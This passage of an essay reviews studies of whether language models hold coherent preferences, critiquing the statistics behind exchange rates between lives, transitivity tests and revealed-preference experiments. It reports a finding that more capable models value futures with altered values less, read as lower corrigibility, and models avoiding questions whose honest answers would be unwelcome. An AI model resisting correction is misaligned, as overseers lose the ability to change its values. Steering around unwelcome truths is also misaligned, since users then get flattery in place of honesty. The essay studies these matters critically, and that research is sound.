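| 0.2 | 0.46 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% |

So "ten to one" can describe a model that almost always favours Japan or one that favours it only slightly. In the bottom row, a slight preference produces a large ratio because the model barely responds to numbers. Given a choice between saving 1,000 Americans and saving 100, it would save the larger group only 59% of the time. That would be a serious fault in any system that advised a hospital, but it would reflect insensitivity to numbers much more than bias against Americans.

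If a differs between countries, the exchange rate changes with the number of lives. Suppose a is 1 for the first country and 0.5 for the second, and b is the same for both. Then 10 lives in the first country are worth 100 in the second, and 100 are worth 10,000. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one rate per pair of countries, which hides this variation.

Some of the exchange rates for wellbeing are also extrapolated. Wellbeing is measured in *quality-adjusted life years*, a unit from health economics equal to one year of healthy life. The fitted curves for GPT-4o cover amounts between about a tenth of a year and ten years, so a direct comparison can have a ratio of at most 100 to 1. But the chart of exchange rates between individuals has a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate beyond 100 to 1 depends on extending a logarithmic curve to amounts that nobody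 asked the model about.

The underlying leanings can still be real. If GPT-4o favours one nationality whenever the numbers are equal, that is a fault, and the paper found it even though the model may give unobjectionable answers when asked directly. It would be better to report how often the model makes each choice alongside the ratio, so that readers can tell a strong preference from a weak one.

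### What the question asks

The exchange rates between lives come from a prompt that asks which of two observations implies a better state of the world, not whom to save. If you learn that 1,000 people in Iceland have survived snakebites, you may be glad for them, but you also learn that Iceland now has a lot of dangerous snakes. You could reasonably prefer the same news from India without valuing Indians more.

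The point matters less for terminal illness, since people die of it everywhere. But the options also omit what happens to the other group. A reader told that 500 people in one country were saved needn't assume that 600 people in another country died as a result. One critic reran the comparisons of lives on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, adding to each option that the other group died. Both models' preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

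The lead author replied that the study was meant to compare states of the world against an assumed starting point, and that spelling out the deaths changes the states being compared, so the utilities needn't be the same. This is a fair defence of the method, but a weaker defence of the claim that GPT-4o will trade ten lives for one, because in a trade, choosing one group means losing the other.

In the limitations section of the revised paper, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the utilities of different models are not perfectly comparable. Each model evaluates outcomes against its own assumptions about the current state of the world, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may give a low utility to news of a cure. They report that this causes little distortion in practice.

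GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar utilities when questions with the same meaning were asked in seven languages, with typing errors, with options labelled "Red" and "Blue", and after long stretches of unrelated computer code. The rankings are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one prompt. However, these checks rely on correlations across many outcomes, which can stay high while small differences change. A gap of 0.46 between two countries could vanish with hardly any effect on a correlation that also covers outcomes several units apart. If *a* is 0.2, losing that gap would change the rate from 10:1 to 1:1.

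The lead author has also said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to one to one. This matters for newer chatbots, many of which reason at length before replying. A model's utilities can therefore differ depending on whether it reasons first, and the lead author accepts that these models have no single utility function.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

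The models had to reply "A" or "B". They could not say that they had no preference or that they would rather not rank people's lives, whereas a person who thinks a question is absurd can refuse to answer it. Mazeika and colleagues describe forced choice as a common technique for studying preferences, and their utility model treats an even split between the two answers as indifference.

The models often picked the same letter whichever option it stood for, rather than splitting evenly between the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders, so it took the money when the money came first and the car when the car came first. With $10,000 on offer it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both. GPT-4o tended to favour "A" in its less confident choices, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B".

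Critics took such order effects as a sign that the preferences were weak or meaningless. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always picking the same letter is how a model shows indifference when it has to choose. In support, they found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting unseen choices across a wide range of models. Order effects were also rarer in larger models.

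Averaging was clearly right, but the improved fit doesn't show that the models were indifferent. It would also appear if they had weak preferences and a bias towards one letter. Suppose a model slightly prefers the car to $3,000 but has a strong habit of answering "A". It answers "A" whichever option has that label, and averaging turns the two replies into an even split. The fit improves because averaging removes the effect of the habit, whether or not the model has a preference.

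A small improvement to one option would test for indifference here, as it did with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car whichever option is listed first. If it still answers "A" both times at $3,100, and even at $5,000, indifference is the wrong description. Either the habit of answering "A" is masking a preference or the model has no settled view of what a car is worth. We can't tell which from the example because its three amounts are too far apart.

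Researchers could also add a third option such as "no preference". A chatbot trained to avoid controversy might choose it for every question about nationality, but researchers could still compare models' forced choices with how often they choose when they can decline. GPT-4o picks a letter when asked to choose between two countries, but denies ranking them when asked directly. Both answers are stated preferences, but researchers fit utilities only to the first.

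### Preferences of a character

A short instruction to answer as someone else can also change most of the same network's preference ranking. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer as various American politicians by putting an instruction such as "You are Joe Biden" before each question. The fitted utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump.

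This suggests that the utilities belong to a character the network is playing, by default a helpful assistant. A defender can reply that people usually talk to this default character, and that its ranking barely changes when the wording does. If GPT-4o normally plays an assistant that favours some nationalities, its users have reason to care, even if it could play a fairer one. But we shouldn't attribute the assistant's utilities to the network as a whole, just as we wouldn't attribute Macbeth's ambitions to the actor playing him.

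One of the more alarming findings is that models with higher MMLU scores gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as a fall in *corrigibility*, or willingness to accept changes to one's values. It might reflect an aversion to being modified, or an assistant character that approves of saving children and so dislikes a future in which it prefers not to save them. Mazeika and colleagues say that the result doesn't show present models resisting such changes. More capable models also gave lower utilities to outcomes that would give them coercive power over others, as we would hope of a helpful assistant.

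Training can change the ranking more permanently. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having Llama-3.3-70B answer each question as six people with profiles drawn from US census data. They then trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to match the assembly's votes on about 10,000 questions. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its preferences about US policies moved away from the cluster formed by most other models.

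They call this *utility control* and contrast it with training that only changes surface behaviour. But the training adjusted which letter the model gave in reply to preference questions, much as other training adjusts which answer it gives to a user. The model's answers to the open-ended questions named its top-ranked outcome 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% after. The new utilities therefore predicted these answers somewhat less well than the old ones had, and neither set predicted most of them.

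## Tests of whether a single utility function can explain a model's choices

A utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still misdescribe its preferences. Suppose a model chooses Cardiff over Bangkok 90% of the time and Bangkok over Amsterdam 90% of the time, but Cardiff over Amsterdam only 60% of the time. The ranking Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam correctly predicts the majority choice in every pair, so it would score 100% on the measure of accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues used. But the 60% is strange, because if Cardiff is well ahead of Bangkok and Bangkok well ahead of Amsterdam, Cardiff should be even further ahead of Amsterdam.

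*Strong stochastic transitivity* makes this expectation precise. If p(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, and p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least 0.5, then p(x, z) must be at least as large as the larger of the two. The model should therefore choose Cardiff over Amsterdam with a probability of at least 0.9, but it falls short by 0.3.

### How much inconsistency noise can explain

Whether a violation of strong stochastic transitivity rules out a single utility function depends on what we assume about the noise. Suppose each option has a fixed utility and the noise has the same distribution for every option. The probability of choosing one option over another then depends only on the gap between their utilities. If Cardiff has a higher utility than Bangkok, and Bangkok a higher utility than Amsterdam, the gap between Cardiff and Amsterdam is the sum of the other two gaps. The model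 will therefore choose Cardiff over Amsterdam at least as often as it chooses Cardiff over Bangkok or Bangkok over Amsterdam, which is what strong stochastic transitivity requires.

The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted is more permissive, because it gives each outcome its own variance. In the earlier example of the two parrots and the bicycle, the bicycle had a much larger variance than either parrot. If the bicycle's mean is lowered from 0.07 to −0.07, the model still picks the parrot with the cage over the parrot alone 90% of the time, and now picks the parrot alone over the bicycle 53% of the time. But it picks the parrot with the cage over the bicycle only 58% of the time, a shortfall of 0.32, even though one set of utilities produced all three figures. This kind of model still can't produce the Cardiff example, because it requires p(x, z) to be at least as large as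 the smaller of p(x, y) and p(y, z).

Alternatively, the model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. If it ranks Cardiff above Bangkok on 90% of occasions and Bangkok above Amsterdam on 90%, it must do both on at least 80%, and on those occasions it also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam. So a mix of rankings could bring the last figure down to 80%, but not to 60%. In general, any mix of rankings satisfies

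p(x, y) + p(y, z) − p(x, z) ≤ 1

and in the Cardiff example the left side is 1.2.

A mix of rankings can even produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- parrot, bicycle, holiday
- bicycle, holiday, parrot
- holiday, parrot, bicycle

Suppose a model switches at random between three equally likely rankings, which are parrot, bicycle, holiday; bicycle, holiday, parrot; and holiday, parrot, bicycle. It will pick the parrot over the bicycle, the bicycle over the holiday, and the holiday over the parrot, each two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in 1785, where the rankings belong to different voters. No mix of rankings can push all three preferences above two thirds, so switching between rankings could not explain a model that made each of these choices 90% of the time.

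### Several rankings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that language models' inconsistencies come from mixes of this kind. They tested seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four sets of 50 items. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people should be sacrificed in a runaway-car dilemma, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They asked about all 1,225 pairs in each set, using four wordings of the question, both orders of the options, and random letters as option labels.

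To find out whether noise around one ranking could explain the answers, they proceeded like this:

1. They scored each item by its average rate of winning against all the others.
2. They fitted a curve that gives the chance of one item beating another from the difference in their scores. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell.
3. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and measured the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity in each.
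4. They compared these shortfalls with the one in the real answers.

The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case. Each wording or order might have produced a different ranking, which could explain this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for each combination of wording and order. The excess remained in all 27 pairs of model and question set for which they report this check. The table gives the excess in percentage points, averaged over all triples of items, including those with no shortfall.

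| Question | Smallest excess | Median excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to sacrifice | 2.6 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 7.8 | 9.2 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Funnier joke | 1.1 (Gemma 4 31B) | 2.4 | 5.8 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Larger city | 0.02 (Qwen 3.6 35B) | 1.7 | 6.3 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Longer half-life | 1.9 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 3.6 | 7.7 (OLMo 3 7B) |

These departures are real but mostly modest. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with random noise can explain them, and they say that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The second claim is true only if the noise is the same for every option. The example of the parrots and the bicycle shows that a model with a separate variance for each outcome can violate strong stochastic transitivity, so this test doesn't rule out the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

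Some individual cases do count against both. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a cycle, and no Thurstonian model has a cycle in its majority choices.

### Do several rankings predict better?

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five rankings. It starts from the *Bradley–Terry* model, which gives each item a score θ and sets the chance that i beats j at

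exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

In the extended version, the language model picks one of its sets of scores at random for each question. With some probability it then answers by coin toss, and otherwise it follows the Bradley–Terry formula with those scores. The coin toss allows for questions on which a model answers at random.

They summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, which is 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. On the sacrifice dilemmas, it ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. (The higher numbers are less reliable, since in tests on simulated data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.)

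A fit to people's answers on the same dilemmas gave one ranking with 59% of the weight, which tended to favour sparing children and pregnant women, and another with 26%, which tended to favour sparing doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's only ranking resembled the first. The human rankings presumably differ because different people gave the answers. In a language model, the same network produces all the answers, perhaps by imitating different kinds of people.

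To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, Chawla and colleagues fitted their model to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest. In most cases, several rankings predicted at least as well as one. The improvement was largest for the half-lives and the sacrifice dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes and cities. They say that one ranking was nearly enough for jokes and cities, but they also estimate that five of the seven models have more than one ranking of jokes and four have at least two rankings of cities. So extra rankings sometimes add little to the predictions. They compared their model only with versions of Bradley–Terry, so we don't know whether a single ranking with a separate variance for each item would have done as well.

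Having several rankings can't explain all the inconsistency either. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and question set, the method found only one ranking. One of these was OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, where the excess shortfall was among the largest in the study.

Having several rankings also does not show that a model has several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main one. Denver is actually the 19th largest US city. These rankings differ on a matter of fact rather than on values, and Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion". They interpret several rankings of moral dilemmas as plural values, but the statistics look the same in both cases. They acknowledge that they would need independent evidence, such as the models' written reasoning or internal activations, to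 show that the rankings are real.

If a model really has several different rankings, its average preferences can mislead users. Someone who asks a chatbot a moral question gets one reply, which may come from a ranking that differs from the average. Two models can also have similar average rankings even when some of their underlying rankings differ.

### Whether stated payments agree

A person would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $420 for another. If the rooms cost $200 and $250, she gains $100 from the first and $170 from the second, so the price of the second could rise by $70 before she would be equally happy with either. If she says it could rise by only $40, her answers are inconsistent by $30.

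In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether language models' answers agree in this way when the questions are about someone else's preferences rather than the model's own. Each prompt briefly described a person, such as someone who mainly wants to keep the nightly price low, and asked the model either for the most that person would pay for an item or for the price change that would make two offers equally good. Developers are starting to build shopping and planning systems on such answers, so the answers matter even if the model has no preferences of its own.

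The study covered flights, apartments and hotels, with three descriptions for each. Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, repeated every question 15 times, and averaged the answers. They then looked for the dollar value of each item that best fitted all the averages. The table shows the typical remaining error (root mean square), in dollars and as a percentage of the average price.

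| Items | Most consistent model | Least consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | $8, 2.1% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | $18, 5.0% (Qwen 3.6 27B) |
| Apartments, per month | $38, 1.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) | $142, 6.1% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Hotels, per night | $104, 18.9% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | $247, 44.9% (Qwen 3.6 27B) |

The hotel errors are large, but the hotel test was harder than the flight test. There were only three kinds of room, so Ford and colleagues had three adjustable values to fit 23 averages for each description, compared with 19 values to fit 38 averages for flights. Some of the hotel offers were also strange, such as a half-star hotel at $1,000 a night.

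For all six models, the tests rejected the claim that one set of values fitted every description. They did so for all nine descriptions in five of the models and for four in Qwen. Qwen's fewer rejections don't show that it was the most consistent model, because its answers probably varied so much that 15 repetitions often couldn't distinguish inconsistency from chance. Its errors were also the largest for flights and hotels.

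The clearest disagreements were between answers to the two kinds of question. The payment for exchanging two offers differed detectably from the figure implied by the separate valuations in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the two answers implied that the person preferred different offers. A shopping assistant could therefore buy a different flight depending on which question its developers chose.

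The models' payments also became less consistent when a move between two offers was split into smaller steps through intermediate offers. The payments for the steps should add up to the payment for moving directly. In a small additional test with four such paths, GPT-OSS 120B's average error grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen, and Claude Opus 4.8's grew from 6% to 17%.

These results rule out a utility function only if the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. A coherent person can fail the test if each dollar matters more to her when she has less money. Suppose she has $1,000, and her utility is the natural logarithm of the money she has left, plus ln 2 for one room or ln 4 for a better one. She would pay at most $500 for the first room and $750 for the better one. These valuations differ by $250, so if the first room costs $100, they imply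 that she would pay up to $350 for the better room instead. She would actually pay up to $550, because ln 2 + ln 900 equals ln 4 + ln 450.

This effect should be small when the price is a small part of someone's budget, so it can't easily explain disagreements over a flight. It could matter more for a price-conscious traveller considering $1,000 a night. Ford and colleagues also did not put the same questions to people, so we don't know whether people would do better. A model that faithfully reported a person's inconsistent answers would fail the test.

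### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the models' own judgments. They used short descriptions of people violating one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. A model saw two violations and had to say which was morally worse. The researchers used six sets of violations, ordered from most to least severe, and presented all 21 pairs in each set in both orders.

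The five models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, all with reasoning switched off. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that each model gave to answering "1" and "2", instead of asking each question repeatedly. This produced 60 groups of 21 probabilities, which they checked against three requirements.

| Requirement | Groups that met it, out of 60 | GPT-5.2's groups, out of 12 |
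|---|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the majority choice in every pair | 36 | 10 |
| The model follows one ranking at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 | 6 |
| Some mix of rankings gives all the probabilities exactly | 13 | 5 |

Although Wasson and colleagues emphasise the failures, 36 of the 60 groups fit a ranking, which is far better than chance. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of majority choice, or 0.24%, fit one. A single cycle also makes a group fail, even if the cycle consists of near-ties such as 51%, 51% and 51%.

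The low score for mixes of rankings is evidence against the idea that models are inconsistent because they have several rankings. (Wasson and colleagues call such a mix a "general random utility model", whereas Chawla and colleagues use "random utility model" for a single set of scores with noise.) However, the requirement is very strict for confident models. If a model always chooses x over y and y over z, it must also always choose x over z, so choosing x over z 99% of the time is a failure. A count of failures treats this small shortfall the same as the much larger one in the Cardiff example.

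The effect of order is more worrying, because reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking or the cycles for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one set, Grok originally ranked a woman who swerves to run over a squirrel as the worst offender, and a coach's wife who sponsors a bake sale for the rival team as the least bad. With the order reversed, Grok ranked the coach's wife third worst and the driver sixth.

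This might also mean some of the successes are spurious. If the pairs always list the seven violations in the same sequence, a model that always answers "1" will produce a perfect ranking, with each violation worse than all those after it. Reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. Grok's two rankings are nearly opposites, which is what a strong bias of this kind would cause.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all severities and both orders, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mix of rankings. All four models put physical care first and loyalty last. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate groups. Wasson and colleagues call this average ranking an artefact of averaging.

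I think this criticism is right about averaging over different situations but too harsh about averaging over the order of the options. Averaging over order can remove a model's bias towards one position if the bias is about the same in every pair. Averaging over situations that involve a squirrel, a cat and a cow is harder to justify, because a model could sensibly judge them differently. The average ranking also may not be a ranking of principles. People had rated the violations of physical care as worse than those of loyalty in all six sets, so a model that judged only severity would put them in the same order.

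### Choosing between portfolios

Models do much better when the options differ in only two numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and scored the choices from 0 to 1 on six properties.

| Property | What a perfect score requires | Range of scores |
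|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | It is equally likely to choose either of two identical portfolios | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | It prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 for every model |
| Transitivity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | 0.857 to 1 |
| Continuity | As a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one, its preference switches at some point | 1 for every model |
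| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse option doesn't change the odds between the other two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Some of these properties are easier to satisfy than they sound. Completeness here means only that the model picks a listed letter, which doesn't show whether its preferences have gaps. The continuity score doesn't distinguish a gradual change of preference from a sudden jump. The transitivity scores are more informative, because a model that chose at random would score about 0.5.

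The low reflexivity scores show that most models strongly favour one position when the portfolios are identical. This does no harm by itself, because both choices are the same, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for it elsewhere by averaging over both orders.

The failures of independence are more serious. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.122, which corresponds to a clearly worse third option changing the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even chance of choosing one of them into a 94% chance. Adding such an option usually changes the strength of the preference but not the ranking, so it affects choices mainly when the model is close to indifferent.

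Buchanan and Foster also point out that the formula language models use to turn internal scores into probabilities is mathematically the same as a random utility model. For any single question, this is true by construction, so it is no more evidence of a model's preferences than the utility function we built for the twitching robot was evidence of its goals. We learn about a model's preferences only if the same utilities explain its choices across many questions.

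For portfolios, a simple formula did quite well:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose these two models choose between a portfolio with a 5% expected return and a standard deviation of 10, and one with a 10% expected return and a standard deviation of 30. Qwen's values for the two portfolios are about 4.6 and 6.9, so it should take the riskier one. Ministral's are about 3.6 and −1.4, so it should take the safer one. People who let a chatbot invest their money may therefore get different portfolios depending on which company's chatbot they use.

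Further training can replace these preferences, although the paper calls them "innate". Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two other levels of risk aversion and report that its choices then matched the targets closely.

### Spending a budget

Economists also test consistency by giving people a budget and seeing what they buy at different prices. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on coffee and cake. When coffee costs $1 and cake costs $2, it buys 2 coffees and 4 cakes. When coffee costs $2 and cake costs $1, it buys 4 coffees and 2 cakes. Each time, it spends the full $10 when it could have bought the other bundle for $8.

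No utility function that values more of each good fits these purchases. At the original prices, the agent chose 2 coffees and 4 cakes when it could have bought 6 coffees and 2 cakes. The bundle it chose must therefore be better than 4 coffees and 2 cakes, which has fewer coffees and no more cakes than the one it passed up. At the new prices, it chose 4 coffees and 2 cakes when it could have bought 2 coffees and 6 cakes. By the same reasoning, 4 coffees and 2 cakes must be better than 2 coffees and 4 cakes, so each bundle would have to be better than the other.

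The assumption that more is better is essential, because an agent that didn't care what it had could buy anything without contradicting itself. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of purchases contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer cycles, some utility function that values more of each good explains them all.

Passing with two budgets is weak evidence that a single utility function explains an agent's choices. An agent that picked a random point on each budget line would contradict itself only if it bought fewer than 10/3 coffees at the original prices and fewer than 10/3 cakes at the new ones. Each of these events has a probability of one third, so the agent would pass eight times out of nine. A serious test needs many budgets that overlap in different ways.

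Chen and co-authors ran tests of this kind on GPT in 2023. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports that they found some evidence of economic rationality, but that the results were highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results are only weak evidence about current ones, but later researchers have repeatedly found the same sensitivity.

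### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from researchers asking about different kinds of choices. Any sensible formula for combining a portfolio's return and risk ranks all portfolios, so a model that compares returns and risks in a regular way will be transitive almost automatically. There is no obvious formula for comparing moral wrongs, such as rigging a card game and making a rude remark. It would be a mistake to infer from a model's coherent investments that it ranks moral wrongs coherently, or from cycles in its moral rankings that it would invest badly.

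The studies also differ in whose preferences they test, and some don't test preferences at all. Contradictory estimates of what a traveller would pay may be mistakes about the traveller, while inconsistent answers about the size of Denver are factual errors. Only questions that ask for the model's own choice or judgement bear directly on whether it has a utility function, and even then the prompt may give the model a character to play. For example, half of the wordings in the joke experiment told the model that it was a comedian.

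Researchers also set different standards for calling preferences coherent. Mazeika and colleagues reported that about 2.5% of triples formed a cycle in GPT-4o's choices, and presented this as evidence of coherence. Wasson and colleagues tested groups of seven moral violations, found no cycles in 60% of the groups, and presented this as evidence against coherence. Yet their models may well have been about as consistent as GPT-4o. Seven violations contain 35 triples, and if each triple independently had a 2.5% chance of forming a cycle, only about 41% of groups would contain none.

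The studies treat noise differently. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options and let each outcome have its own variance, which treats a lot of inconsistency as noise. Chawla and colleagues counted only the inconsistency that exceeded what their simpler model of noise would produce. Wasson and colleagues analysed each order separately and made no allowance for small deviations. If we regard a preference for the option listed first as noise, we should average it away before looking for a utility function, but it still affects the answer a user gets from asking once.

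These tests support a rough ranking of outcomes much better than they support precise utilities. Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates between lives depend on how strongly GPT-4o prefers one outcome to another, but Buchanan and Foster found that adding an option nobody should want can greatly change the strength of a model's preferences. A model may therefore reliably prefer saving 1,000 people to saving 10 without having a stable exchange rate between lives in one country and lives in another.

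## Whether measured preferences predict what models do

GPT-4o's utility ranking of outcomes had no consequences for anyone by itself. It would matter much more if it also affected the advice GPT-4o gives, the work it chooses or how well it does that work. Researchers have tested for all three effects in various models, and have found strong effects on some of these behaviours and hardly any on others.

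### General principles and particular cases

The simplest test compares a model's answers to general questions with its answers about particular situations. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) put 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then described specific situations to which the same principles applied. They measured how much the probability of following a principle changed between the general questions and the specific situations. The average change was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. For example, a model that endorsed a principle 90% of the time in general but followed it in only 53% of specific cases would show a change of 0.37.

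Some of these changes are not inconsistencies. GPT's stated principle was that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would steer a car into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues count this as abandoning the principle, but the principle only covered sacrificing one person, and someone could reasonably draw the line there.

Other questions don't ask for the model's own preferences. One asks whether people care more about looks or money in a partner, then tells the model that it is Peter and has to choose between two women. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to treating the model as a person. The answers still revealed a stereotype, since GPT chose the better-looking partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate, although both had the same choice of looks and incomes. It explained Kate's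 choice by compatibility and didn't mention her sex.

Gu and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions even when told to choose. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues studied how neutral answers affect the results. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. They used each set of answers to rank the values and measured how well the rankings matched.

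| Comparing values in general | Deciding dilemmas | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | Must choose | Much better |
| May answer "equal" or "depends" | May answer "equal" or "depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the general comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues left those answers out of the ranking, so it used only comparisons on which the model had a definite view, without the noise from forced picks.

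Many models gave neutral answers to most of the dilemmas, so the poor match in the last row doesn't mean that their values have no influence on their decisions. If a model answered neutrally 99% of the time, only 30 dilemmas would remain from which to rank 16 values, and any correlation based on them would be unreliable. But the neutral answers suggest that forced choices make models' preferences look more definite than they are, although some of the neutrality may just be caution learned in training.

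Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before the dilemmas. This often made the match worse, and consistently did so for Claude models.

Measured preferences should match a model's actions more closely when both concern the same behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* notes that broad personality traits predict particular actions weakly even in people. For example, a woman's stated intention to go to the dentist on Tuesday is a better guide to whether she will go than a measure of her conscientiousness. But asking models to make choices instead of describing themselves doesn't remove the mismatch. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' one-off choices implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than their choices in strategic games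 did.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A dilemma about a runaway car is hypothetical however much detail it contains. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore gave models choices that they had to carry out. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each trial, the model named one of two options on the first line of its reply and then started work on it. There were three experiments:

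- In one, the model chose between a task and a version twice as long. Some of the tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors.
- In another, it chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora.
- In the last, it chose between two pieces of professional work from GDPval, a benchmark that covers 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut these replies off after 300 tokens, without warning the models, so the models only began the work.

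When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious tasks. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call it "tedium aversion" and find it surprising, because developers often reward models for doing tedious work.

The reward may explain some of it, because the tedious tasks have right answers. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time has a 45% chance of getting a list of 80 entirely right, but only a 20% chance with a list of 160. If training rewarded it only for flawless lists, it might well learn to prefer short ones. This doesn't apply to metaphors, because a model can't get them wrong in the same way.

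The models strongly preferred some kinds of question to others. Wang and colleagues report these preferences in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically over 600 points, which means that it would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. Models liked explaining concepts and solving technical problems, and disliked recommending products and making ethical judgements.

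They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's score by 310 points, enough to reduce an even chance of being chosen to about 14%. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". It may well come from training for approval, but avoiding a question is different from answering it falsely. A chatbot usually can't swap the café owner's question for an easier one, so we still need to know whether it answers him honestly.

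The most popular questions were 20 that Wang and colleagues constructed by letting models write whatever they liked, then using a language model to devise questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every kind of question that people had asked. Style may be part of the reason, since the models also preferred well-written questions and the questions on Quora are often badly written. The models may also have picked the questions whose answers they were already most likely to write. That would still be a preference in Wang and colleagues' sense, a disposition to choose one thing over another, but it needn't involve enjoying the task.

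When the models had free time to write, they produced very similar essays. Another language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. The models behaved less alike when they also had a command line and web search. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

The models also agreed more on kinds of question than on sectors of the economy, with a typical correlation between two models' rankings of 0.79 for questions and 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors. Among the sectors, professional and technical services ranked highest and real estate ranked lowest.

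More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices on the questions, as Mazeika and colleagues had found for stated preferences. The evidence from the professional tasks is weaker. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that strongly favoured either the first or the second position, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

All three experiments required the models to start what they chose, so we can't tell whether this requirement changed their choices. The experiments show that models have fairly stable preferences about which work to take on, but not whether a model works harder for something it prefers.

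### Offering models what they prefer

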